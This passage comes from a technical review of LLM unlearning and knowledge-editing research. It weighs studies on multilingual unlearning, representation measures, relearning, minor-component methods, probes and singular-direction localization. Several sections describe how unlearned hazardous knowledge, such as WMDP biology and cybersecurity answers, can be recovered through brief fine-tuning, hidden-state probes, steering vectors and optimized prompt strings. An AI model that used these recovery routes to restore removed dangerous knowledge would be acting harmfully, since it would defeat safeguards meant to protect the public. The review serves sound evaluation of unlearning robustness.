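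The result of an unlearning test also depends on the language of the questions. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about TOFU's invented authors in one language, then trained it to reply "I don't know" to questions about a few of them in the same language or another. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 93% on English questions. Unlearning in English lowered this score by 90 points, but unlearning in Chinese lowered it by only 7. Unlearning in Chinese also lowered the score on Chinese questions from 14% to 6%, so testing only in Chinese would not have shown that the model could still answer most of the English questions.

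A model that had learned the facts in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English, but unlearning in English cut its Turkish score from 99% to 44%. An output check should therefore cover both the language in which the model learned the facts and the language used for unlearning.

### Checking representations

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues compare the original, unlearned and relearned versions of a model. Besides CKA and the cosine between first principal components, they use the shift of the average representation along the original model's first two components. They condense this shift into one number, the mean PCA distance:

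d = (1/L) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts along the two components in one layer, and the sum runs over all L layers. The distance is in the same units as the representations, so layers with large values dominate it, and distances from different models aren't comparable.

Fisher information, their remaining measure, describes weights. For weight wᵢ it is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p/∂wᵢ)²]

averaged over a set of texts, where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. A large Fᵢ means that a small change to the weight strongly affects the model's predictions. If most of the values fall towards zero, the predictions have become insensitive to the weights.

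After a single round of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, CKA and the cosine both stayed near 1 in every layer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the representations were largely intact. That is plausible, but both measures could miss changes in the minor components. CKA gives these components little weight, and the cosine only compares the direction of the first component, which can change little when it carries far more variance than the second.

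### Traces along leading singular directions

Chen and colleagues tested whether someone could tell that a model had undergone unlearning. They applied RMU and NPO to four models, using the hazardous topics of WMDP as the forget set. They trained classifiers to distinguish each unlearned model from its original, using either the text of the models' answers or their final-layer representations. The table shows the text classifier's accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. UltraChat is a set of everyday chat prompts.

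| Model | RMU, WMDP prompts | RMU, MMLU prompts | RMU, UltraChat prompts | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

With final-layer representations, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time for every model, method and type of prompt.

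To locate the traces, Chen and colleagues collected representations from answers to 3,000 MMLU questions, centred them and applied SVD. NPO clearly shifted the final-layer representations along the first singular vector. RMU caused no visible shift there, so a researcher who checked only that vector in the final layer would have concluded that RMU left no trace. Its trace appeared along the first singular vector of the down-projection outputs in or near the layers it had trained, such as layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B. A classifier could still recognise RMU from the final layer, so the difference must have reached that layer in a form that the first singular vector does not capture.

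A visible trace shows that the model changed, but not that the knowledge is gone. After NPO, Qwen2.5-14B still answered 45.9% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 53.0% before and 25% for guessing, yet the text classifier recognised the unlearned model almost every time. In Zephyr-7B, by contrast, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.7% to 30.6%, but the model's answers to everyday prompts showed no detectable sign of unlearning.

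A strong trace can also reflect general damage. NPO lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score from 72.4% to 41.5%, which alone could make its answers easy to recognise. As with measured rotation, the tests lack a control for unrelated fine-tuning. They should also check whether a detector can distinguish unlearned models from models fine-tuned on something else. The traces also differ between models, and a classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's representations did little better than guessing on the other three.

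### Relearning as a test

If brief fine-tuning brings the answers back, unlearning probably hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Xu and colleagues combine this test with a check for side effects. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance falls sharply on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set. This gives four regimes, and the goal of unlearning is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. They don't set numerical thresholds, so borderline cases are a matter of judgment.

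A single-request unlearning experiment on Yi-6B used computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. With the mildest settings, gradient ascent lowered these to 65.4% and 54.0%, while NPO lowered them only to 76.2% and 64.7%. After relearning on the forget set, most scores returned to within four points of the original model's.

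Xu and colleagues classify all of this as reversible and non-catastrophic, and describe the loss on the retain set as only 2–5%. But their own figures for gradient ascent show a retain-set loss of 11.5 to 16 points, almost as large as the loss on the forget set, which makes it hard to call the method's effect non-catastrophic or even targeted.

The model also received 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table shows gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

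| Learning rate, in millionths | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Mean PCA distance on forget set, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133.2, 104.6 |

All three models looked badly damaged after unlearning, but two recovered completely with relearning. Mean PCA distance, measured before relearning, distinguished these two from the third more clearly than accuracy did. With only three settings, though, the learning rate would have predicted recovery just as well. The model that didn't recover also had a mean PCA distance of 121.5 on the retain set, so its failure to recover reflects general damage to the model rather than erasure of the targeted knowledge.

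The same run shows how a privacy score can mislead. A membership inference test uses the probabilities a model gives to texts to predict which ones were in its training data, and a score of 50% is no better than chance. After relearning, the test scored 74.5% on the broken model, above the original 70.8%, although the model's accuracy on the forget set was only 2.1%. The test only measures whether the model gives different probabilities to forget-set and retain-set texts.

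Two of the relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may help the model organise what it relearns. A simpler explanation is that relearning used the forget set, so the model had extra training on the test texts. This is a weakness of the design, because the scores do not distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

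Xiao and colleagues avoid this with a design from Deeb and Roger. They split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearn both, relearn one and test on the other. Answers that return in the second part were not in the relearning texts, so they probably come from something left in the weights, though the two parts may still overlap a little. The ideal control would be a model retrained without the forget set and then given the same relearning. Only recovery beyond that model's score would count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

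The result also depends on the relearning data. Xu and colleagues found one case where unlearning seemed irreversible but not catastrophic. The method was a form of gradient ascent that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated texts raised it only to 31.5%. The forget-set representations had moved about three times as far as the retain-set ones. But retain-set accuracy had fallen by 14 points, and this relearning used no forget-set data. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored performance.

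### Why dominant components may recover first

Xiao and colleagues explain easy recovery by the directions in which unlearning moves the representations. Let hₒ, hᵤ and hᵣ be the representation of a token in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let vₖ be the k-th principal component of the original representations on the forget set. They define two ratios:

change ratioₖ = |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vⱼ|

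recovery ratioₖ = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ

The change ratio is a component's share of the total movement during unlearning. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the component's own movement that relearning undoes, where 1 is a full return and 0 is none. Suppose unlearning moves a representation from (10, 1) to (4, 0.8), and relearning moves it to (9.4, 0.82). The change ratios are 97% and 3%, and the recovery ratios are 0.9 and 0.1.

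In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little and recovered less. Their recovery ratios are also less reliable because the denominator is small. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate after relearning would raise its ratio from 0.1 to 0.6.

The theory predicts that after T steps of relearning

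recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along component k and c is a constant. If a component with a variance of 100 has recovered by 90%, one with a variance of 1 has recovered by only 2.3%, and needs 100 times as many steps to catch up.

The formula is easiest to derive for a single linear layer. Let W* be its weights before unlearning, and let relearning minimise ½E‖Wx − W*x‖² over centred inputs x with covariance S. The gradient is (W − W*)S. Since Svₖ = σₖ²vₖ, a step of size η gives

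(Wₜ₊₁ − W*)vₖ = (1 − ησₖ²)(Wₜ − W*)vₖ

The error in the layer's response to vₖ shrinks by the same factor at every step, and after T steps about exp(−ησₖ²T) of it remains. The error shrinks slowly along minor components, where σₖ is small, because inputs rarely vary much in those directions and so provide little training signal.

Xiao and colleagues need the result for the movement of representations in a full network, and this takes stronger assumptions. They assume that all changes are small enough for a first-order approximation. A training step on text x then moves the representation of another text x′ by

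Δh(x′) = −ηK(x′, x)g(x)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, and the matrix K describes how training on one text affects the other. They set K to κI, the identity matrix times a constant, for every pair of texts. Taken literally, each step would move the representations of all texts by the same vector, so unlearning could not treat the forget set and the retain set differently.

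They also assume that g varies mostly along the dominant components, so the typical movement during unlearning is proportional to σₖ. In their proof for RMU, they treat the target cu as small noise, although Chen and colleagues used values of c from 6.5 to 460, depending on the model.

For relearning, the theory also assumes that the new texts have the same principal components as the forget set. The exponential formula is not fully derived. It doesn't follow from K = κI alone, because that assumption would make every component recover at the same rate if relearning pulled each representation straight back to its old value. The measurements agree with the predicted order, in which dominant components recover first, but many other formulas would predict that order too.

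The formula implies that minor components also recover in the end. Xiao and colleagues add an argument for why they may not. Let ρ be the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. In a batch of B texts, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the relearning gradient is about

√(Bρ/(1 − ρ))

If ρ is close to zero, the texts' effects point in unrelated directions and cancel out. The argument depends on ρ being near zero for minor components, which one could check by measuring it.

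### Unlearning in the minor components

If minor components recover slowly, unlearning should act there. Minor component unlearning (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, removes the dominant part of each representation before computing the loss:

h′ = h − Σ (h·vₖ)vₖ, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here v₀ is the direction of the average representation, and the others are the first K − 1 principal components. The paper calls this formula a projection, which is exactly right only if v₀ is at right angles to the other directions. If v₀ coincided with v₁, the formula would subtract the component along that direction twice, reversing its sign.

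They combine MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the feed-forward outputs to be orthogonal to their original values. They also combine it with CIR, which *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) introduced. CIR removes dominant components from the gradient before each update, while MCU changes the loss.

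The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
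| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Here, adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowers accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 points and lowers MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points. Adding MCU to RMU with CIR lowers accuracy after relearning by a further 7.2 points. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a loss restricted to minor components can still produce weight updates that move the dominant ones. CIR may filter out those updates, which could explain why MCU helps more when combined with it. MCU without CIR was more useful on a set of questions about the dates of historical events, where it reduced RMU's accuracy after relearning from 64.3% to 54.9%.

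Xiao and colleagues also report the gap between accuracy before and after relearning, but accuracy after relearning is the safer number to compare because the gap makes MCU look better than it is. With MLP Breaking and CIR, MCU narrows the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Half of that improvement comes from higher accuracy before relearning, which rose from 20.2% to 25.9%. The original 20.2% is also below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the original gap may reflect a return to guessing rather than recovered knowledge.

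The best evidence for the theory is a control that removes directions other than the dominant ones. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing 32 random directions from the representations left accuracy after relearning at 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. Removing 32 components from just below the dominant ones gave 36.9%, and removing the dominant ones gave 31.6%. The effect therefore depended on which directions were removed, not just how many. The average direction can also matter. On the biology questions, leaving it out of MCU raised accuracy after relearning from 26.4% to 35.4%, which is worse than CIR without MCU (29.7%).

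The results for MLP Breaking combined with CIR don't fit the theory as neatly. Most of the movement in representations was still in the dominant components, yet the combination resisted relearning far better than MLP Breaking alone. Part of CIR's benefit must therefore come from something other than the location of the movement, perhaps from reaching the same level of forgetting with less disturbance to everything else.

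### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, also filter gradients, but they weaken the dominant directions instead of removing them. They add up the weight gradient over the forget set and compute its leading singular vectors, 512 by default. On both the input and output sides, they multiply each leading direction by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is its singular value and λ_min is the smallest of the leading values. A direction with strength λᵢ in the summed gradient therefore ends up with strength λ_min²/λᵢ, which makes the strongest leading directions the weakest. For example, if λ_min is 1, a direction with a strength of 100 ends up with 0.01.

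Sondej and colleagues, whose argument resembles that of Xiao and colleagues, measured how much of the weight update fell along the top 50 principal components of the forget-set inputs. The share was 34% during relearning and 33–41% with existing unlearning methods, but only about 6% with RepSelect. RepSelect suppresses those directions by design, so the 6% mainly confirms that its filter works.

They also argue that the top components are not specific to the forget set, because these components account for more than a third of the retain set's variance. By their own measurements, however, the forget set's variance is about four times the retain set's in the top components and only 1.3 to 1.4 times in the bottom ones, so the top components are more specific to the forget set in relative terms. The case for avoiding them depends on the absolute amount of retain-set variance they carry, which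 makes any change there more disruptive.

Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five datasets and stopped each method once it had disrupted the model's handling of ordinary text by the same small amount. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five other methods. The ratios are large partly because NPO and RMU had hardly reduced the probability within that limit.

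The absolute results vary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the right answer on WMDP biology was 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after relearning. For harmful answers about animal abuse, relearning raised the per-token probability from 0.128 to 0.178, about 13% below the level without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions compound over tokens, so a given 50-token answer has 0.1% of its original probability. But the same harmful content can be worded in many ways, so this doesn't mean that the model has become a thousand times less likely to produce it.

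RepSelect and MCU are hard to compare because RepSelect was tested against five other methods that don't include MCU or CIR, and the two papers use different tests and different limits on disruption. In a later experiment, Sondej and colleagues found that RepSelect worked better when they took the singular vectors from the retain set's gradient and divided by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from sparing directions that the retain set uses, which would allow more forgetting for the same disruption.

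### Where the knowledge remains

Reisizadeh and colleagues keep the hidden representations fixed and try to read the answers from them. Relearning can't show where the knowledge was hidden, because it changes the whole network.

They first prove that a model's output can hide what its representations contain. The model computes a score for each token as Mr + b, where r is the last hidden representation, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose Mv has the same value λ in every entry for some direction v. Moving r by an amount t along v then adds tλ to every score, and

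exp(sᵢ + tλ)/Σ exp(sⱼ + tλ) = exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ)

so the probabilities stay exactly the same. A fact stored along v would be present in r but invisible in the output. The full theorem also covers directions to which the output responds only weakly.

SVD can find the directions that affect the output least. After subtracting the average row of M from every row, these are the right singular vectors with the smallest singular values. The theorem shows that knowledge can be hidden in such directions, but not that unlearning methods hide it there.

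Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether unlearned models still held the removed knowledge by training a separate output matrix at each layer to produce forget-set answers. They used 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, a set of news articles and WMDP biology, these probes recovered facts that the models no longer gave as output. In one news example, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year 2004, while a probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. On the usual multiple-choice biology questions, RMU left the model with lower accuracy than NPO did (31.2% against 42.5%), but the probes recovered more from RMU's hidden representations.

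The probes were trained on answers from the forget set. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so the training answers may help the probes predict the test answers. Running the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set would show how well they can predict answers the model never learned.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also used the probes during unlearning, penalising the model for whatever the probes could recover. On the news articles, this lowered verbatim recall after relearning to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. Recall of facts was 45.3, compared with 50.1 for that method and 63.7 for the original model. On TOFU, the score after relearning was 20.4, the same as with plain NPO. Making facts harder to read from hidden representations therefore helped in one test, but most of the factual knowledge in the news articles survived.

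To find the layers where unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues compared the hidden representations of the same question before and after unlearning. They found the representations closely aligned in the early and middle layers, with the main difference in the later ones. They take this as a sign that the model still retrieves the fact but no longer expresses it, though they note that high cosine similarity doesn't prove that a model is retrieving anything.

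Their principal component analysis is harder to interpret. They expected successful unlearning to return the representations to those of the base model, which had never seen the invented authors, and found that it didn't. But the unlearned model was supposed to retain its knowledge of 99% of these authors, so even a perfect method should give a model that differs from the base model, and the right comparison is a model that learned only the remaining authors.

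Their strongest evidence comes from steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden representations while it runs. They made a second unlearned model by removing knowledge of different authors, and averaged the change this caused in the hidden representations of English questions. Subtracting that average from the first unlearned model's representations restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. It also restored some answers in the other four languages.

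This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than relearning is. The vector came from questions about other authors and there was no further training, so the recovered facts must still have been in the weights. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. However, the 50% and 90% are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength using the forget set itself. The experiment also covered only a few forgotten authors at a time, and unlearning on a larger scale might change the earlier layers more.

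## What singular directions show about where knowledge is stored

Steering can bring back answers that unlearning had suppressed, so the weights must still contain those facts, but steering doesn't show which weights store them. Researchers often try to locate a fact by finding singular directions that an intervention changed, or directions that affect the answer when removed, but a direction can meet either criterion without storing the fact.

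### Four claims about a direction

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The direction changed | It rotated or rescaled more than random and unrelated updates of the same size would cause |
| It carries information about the fact | A decoder can read the fact from it on held-out examples, but not in a model that never learned the fact |
| The model uses it | Removing or altering it changes the answer more than doing the same to comparable directions |
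| It stores the knowledge | Removing it makes the fact unavailable under other prompts and after relearning, spares other facts, and works better than an equally strong change elsewhere |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. When two singular values are nearly equal, their directions can rotate a long way without any fact being involved. A direction that doesn't affect the softmax output can carry a fact that the model never uses. If a user includes a phone number in a prompt and asks the model to repeat it, directions inside the model carry the number and the model uses them, even though its weights never stored the number.

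Two earlier results are also weaker evidence about where knowledge is stored than they might seem. The REVIVE study found that a few dominant components preserve much of a model's general performance, which is evidence that the model uses those components, not that it stores knowledge in them. MOSE can write thousands of facts without changing any singular value, so a layer can't store those facts in its singular values alone.

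### Old answers that return after an edit

An edited model may give the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when the prompt opens with certain text. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model then completes a plain sentence about the president with Trump, but it returns to Biden if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president. The paper's other two openings are a Wikipedia summary of the old answer and the old answer repeated several times.

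When given Wikipedia summaries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 55.0% after ROME, although both editors scored 100% on the standard prompts. These failure rates aren't typical, because Xie and colleagues built the test from prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the opening, then copied single hidden representations from the run with the opening into the run without it. Copying from early layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. Copying from later layers at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one.

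Xie and colleagues next used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it makes most likely. A few attention modules in later layers raised the probability of the old answer, while the feed-forward layers lowered it. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. They selected the heads whose outputs gave the old answer a logit-lens probability above 0.1 and set those outputs to zero. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, but the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so most of the lost probability went to other answers.

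Xie and colleagues then applied SVD to each selected head's output matrix. This expresses the head's output as a sum of left singular vectors, with prompt-dependent weights. They left out one vector at a time and ranked the vectors by how far the old answer's logit-lens probability fell. A head in Llama-3-8B has at most 128 such vectors, so the top 5% is about six and the top 10% is about 13. The table shows how removing these vectors changed the answer probabilities in models edited with ROME.

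| Model | Old answer: none removed, top 5%, top 10% | New answer: none removed, top 5%, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.4%, 52.8%, 48.6% | 16.1%, 20.5%, 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3%, 55.9%, 51.1% | 11.9%, 17.1%, 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.9%, 56.9%, 53.8% | 17.4%, 20.8%, 22.7% |

The removed vectors contributed to the old answer, but after the larger removal the old answer was still more than twice as likely as the new one. Xie and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors from the same heads, so we don't know how much of the drop would have occurred if random vectors had been removed instead.

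The researchers also decoded the selected vectors directly. In one Llama head, the top 5% of vectors put the old answer among the five most likely tokens in 64% of cases, but in another head the figure was only 6%. The new answer was among the top five in at most about 6% of cases. The gap between the two answers is partly due to the method, because the researchers had selected the vectors for their effect on the old answer.

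ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights, so comparing W with W′ would not have found these singular vectors. The vectors influence whether the edit appears to work, but they don't necessarily store the old fact. The question and the repetition both contain the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary usually does too, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt. An opening that names someone who was never president would test this. If the model then gives that person's name as often as it gave Biden's, the return to Biden is poor evidence that the old fact survived.

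Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 50 subjects, training a separate model for each. For questions that the unlearned model refused to answer, they searched for a string of tokens that would bring back the answer when added to the question. They found such strings for 50 questions about 26 subjects. Removing the top 5% of singular vectors from the selected attention heads lowered the probability of the old answer from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29.0%. For answers of several tokens, they measured only the first token's probability.

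The added string needn't contain the answer, so copying is a less obvious explanation here. But optimization might also find a string that makes the model give a false answer. Searching for strings that produce wrong answers to the same questions would show whether the correct answers are easier to recover.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's designers chose to edit a middle layer partly because restoring hidden representations there had the largest average effect on the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this restoration method, called causal tracing, also predicts where editing works for individual facts. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, even though ROME and MEMIT edits work well within those layers.

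The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues got more informative results by also testing other editors (MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning) and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Even for erasing a fact, the goal closest to unlearning, knowing where tracing had located the fact helped little.

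An edit in one layer may be able to override information from other layers. Suppose five layers each add one point to the right answer's score, and a rival answer has 2.5 points. Removing any one layer leaves the right answer ahead with four points, so no layer looks necessary. But an edit that adds three points to the rival raises its score to 5.5 and changes the answer, even if the edited layer added nothing to the right answer's score. Neither removing one layer at a time nor making the edit would show that five layers shared the fact.

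*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a similar problem with attention heads. To study truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, Wang and Veitch used simple classifiers to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best separated true from false answers. Shifting these heads' outputs along the average difference between true and false answers worked much better than doing the same at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 heads one at a time. Five of these worked about as well as training across the whole model, and none of the five had separated true from false answers well. Truthfulness is a broader behavior than recalling one fact, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, it suggests that the heads in the superficial editing study need to be compared with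 well-chosen interventions on other heads.

Where an edit is made could still affect whether it lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the feed-forward layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. It hypothesizes that edits to the lookup layers are more robust, because editing only the later components leaves the fact in the hidden representations, and an attacker might find another way to extract it.

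Testing this properly requires a model in which the location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by further training existing ones on invented people's personal details. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used three of the groups as the forget set. A localization score measured how well the weight changes during unlearning identified the weights assigned to those three groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

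For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, a variant of NPO called SimNPO suppressed the answers well but scored only 0.515 for localization. A simple gradient method, given the weights to change, scored 0.915. The model it produced also leaked fewer of the forgotten addresses after brief training on other people's data. For numbers, such as phone numbers, the models produced by the two methods resisted this training equally well, so precise targeting helped in some cases but wasn't always necessary.

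SVD would probably not have found these weights. Changing every diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix affects only 0.1% of its entries, but the update has rank 1,000. A rank-one edit usually changes all million entries. A change can therefore be confined to a few weights but spread across many singular directions, or the reverse. Anyone describing where a model stores a fact has to specify whether they mean weights or singular directions.

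### Removing singular components

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that removing minor weight components sometimes improved a model's answers. Its method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), replaces one weight matrix with its best lower-rank approximation. On CounterFact, LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without any training. It worked best on later feed-forward layers, and applying it to early ones made the model worse.

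The benefit varied considerably. Llama-2's accuracy on CounterFact rose only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J's accuracy on a test that requires combining facts stayed at about 19.5%. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix and rank separately for each model and task, using a fifth of the data.

In GPT-J, the largest gains were for facts that appear rarely in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the minor components of the chosen matrix, it produced common words such as "of", or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the minor components hold conflicting answers that keep the model from giving the correct one.

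Minor components may still hold facts even when removing them raises accuracy. An answer that appears after their removal must come from what remains of the model, including all the other layers. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring. If the model writes "the" before naming the right place, its first token counts as wrong, so suppressing common words can raise accuracy without making new facts available. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a related account, in which truncating feed-forward layers suppresses generic words and lets the model infer the answer from its context.

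In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made single ROME edits, then deleted components from the other end of the edited matrix's spectrum, those with the largest singular values. The table shows how often this restored the model's original next token.

| Components deleted | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 32.3% | 5.5% | 31.9% |
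| 5 | 91.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 56.8% |
| 15 | 93.9% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 62.6% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest component had almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine of 0.98, so deleting it mostly undid the edit. In Llama-3-8B, the cosine was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components. The old answers came back because ROME had added something on top of the original weights. This shows where the edit is, but not whether the old fact was ever stored in that matrix. One check would be to set the whole matrix to zero, since any old answers that still appeared would have to come from elsewhere.

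One study removed the smallest components and the other removed the largest, and both uncovered answers that the model hadn't been giving. The removed components had been masking those answers, but neither experiment shows where the answers are stored.

### Directions of loss curvature

SVD ranks the directions of a weight matrix without using information about which inputs the matrix receives or how its outputs affect the model's predictions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Let A be the average of aaᵀ over the inputs a to a matrix, and G the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ.

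Adding εuᵢvⱼᵀ to the matrix shifts its output by ε(vⱼᵀa)uᵢ, which changes the loss by about ε(vⱼᵀa)(uᵢᵀg). If inputs and gradients are independent, the average square of this change is

ε²λᵢμⱼ

The product λᵢμⱼ is therefore an estimate of the Fisher information along that direction, a measure of how sharply the loss curves there. Merullo and colleagues write W in terms of these directions as C = U_GᵀWU_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A. They keep the entries of C with the largest λᵢμⱼ, adding entries until their products reach a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and set the rest to zero.

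Earlier research linked memorized examples to high curvature, but this method removes directions with low curvature. The two are consistent because the method averages curvature across texts. Suppose one text in a thousand has a curvature of 100 along some direction and the rest have zero. The average along that direction is 0.1. Another direction with a curvature of 1 in every text has an average of 1, so the method keeps it and removes the first.

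The table shows how often OLMo-2 models still recited memorized passages word for word after each kind of removal.

| Method | 7B, training text | 7B, famous quotes | 1B, training text | 1B, famous quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 2.8% | 27.7% |
| Minor singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 3.2% | 39.6% |

In the larger model, the two methods worked about equally well, and both made its predictions of ordinary text somewhat worse. Merullo and colleagues edited different layers of that model with each method, so differences between the layers could have affected the result as well as the choice of directions. Their experiment on an image classifier is a cleaner comparison because they edited the same two layers with both methods. Both cut the share of memorized wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy on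 new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature method, but only to 67.8% with SVD.

Directions ranked by curvature also respond to text differently from singular directions. At one layer of the 7B model, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Singular directions showed no such consistent pattern, and in the last layer the dominant ones responded more strongly to memorized text. A small singular value is therefore not a reliable sign that a direction is used for memorization.

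Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the model had lost after the curvature edit. It kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a 78% drop for the chief executives of companies, and changed little on common relations, such as a country's largest city.

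In LASER, Sharma and colleagues found that removing minor components helped GPT-J with rare facts, which seems to be the opposite of what Merullo and colleagues found. But Sharma and colleagues chose each removal because it improved the answers, while Merullo and colleagues chose theirs to suppress recitation. The two studies also used different models and removed different directions. Running both removals on the same layers and facts would show whether the directions explain the difference.

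The curvature results are good evidence that recalling memorized text depends on directions that matter for few texts. They are weaker evidence that the memorized text is stored in those directions, because Merullo and colleagues expect that it could return after further training.

### How SVD mixes separate facts

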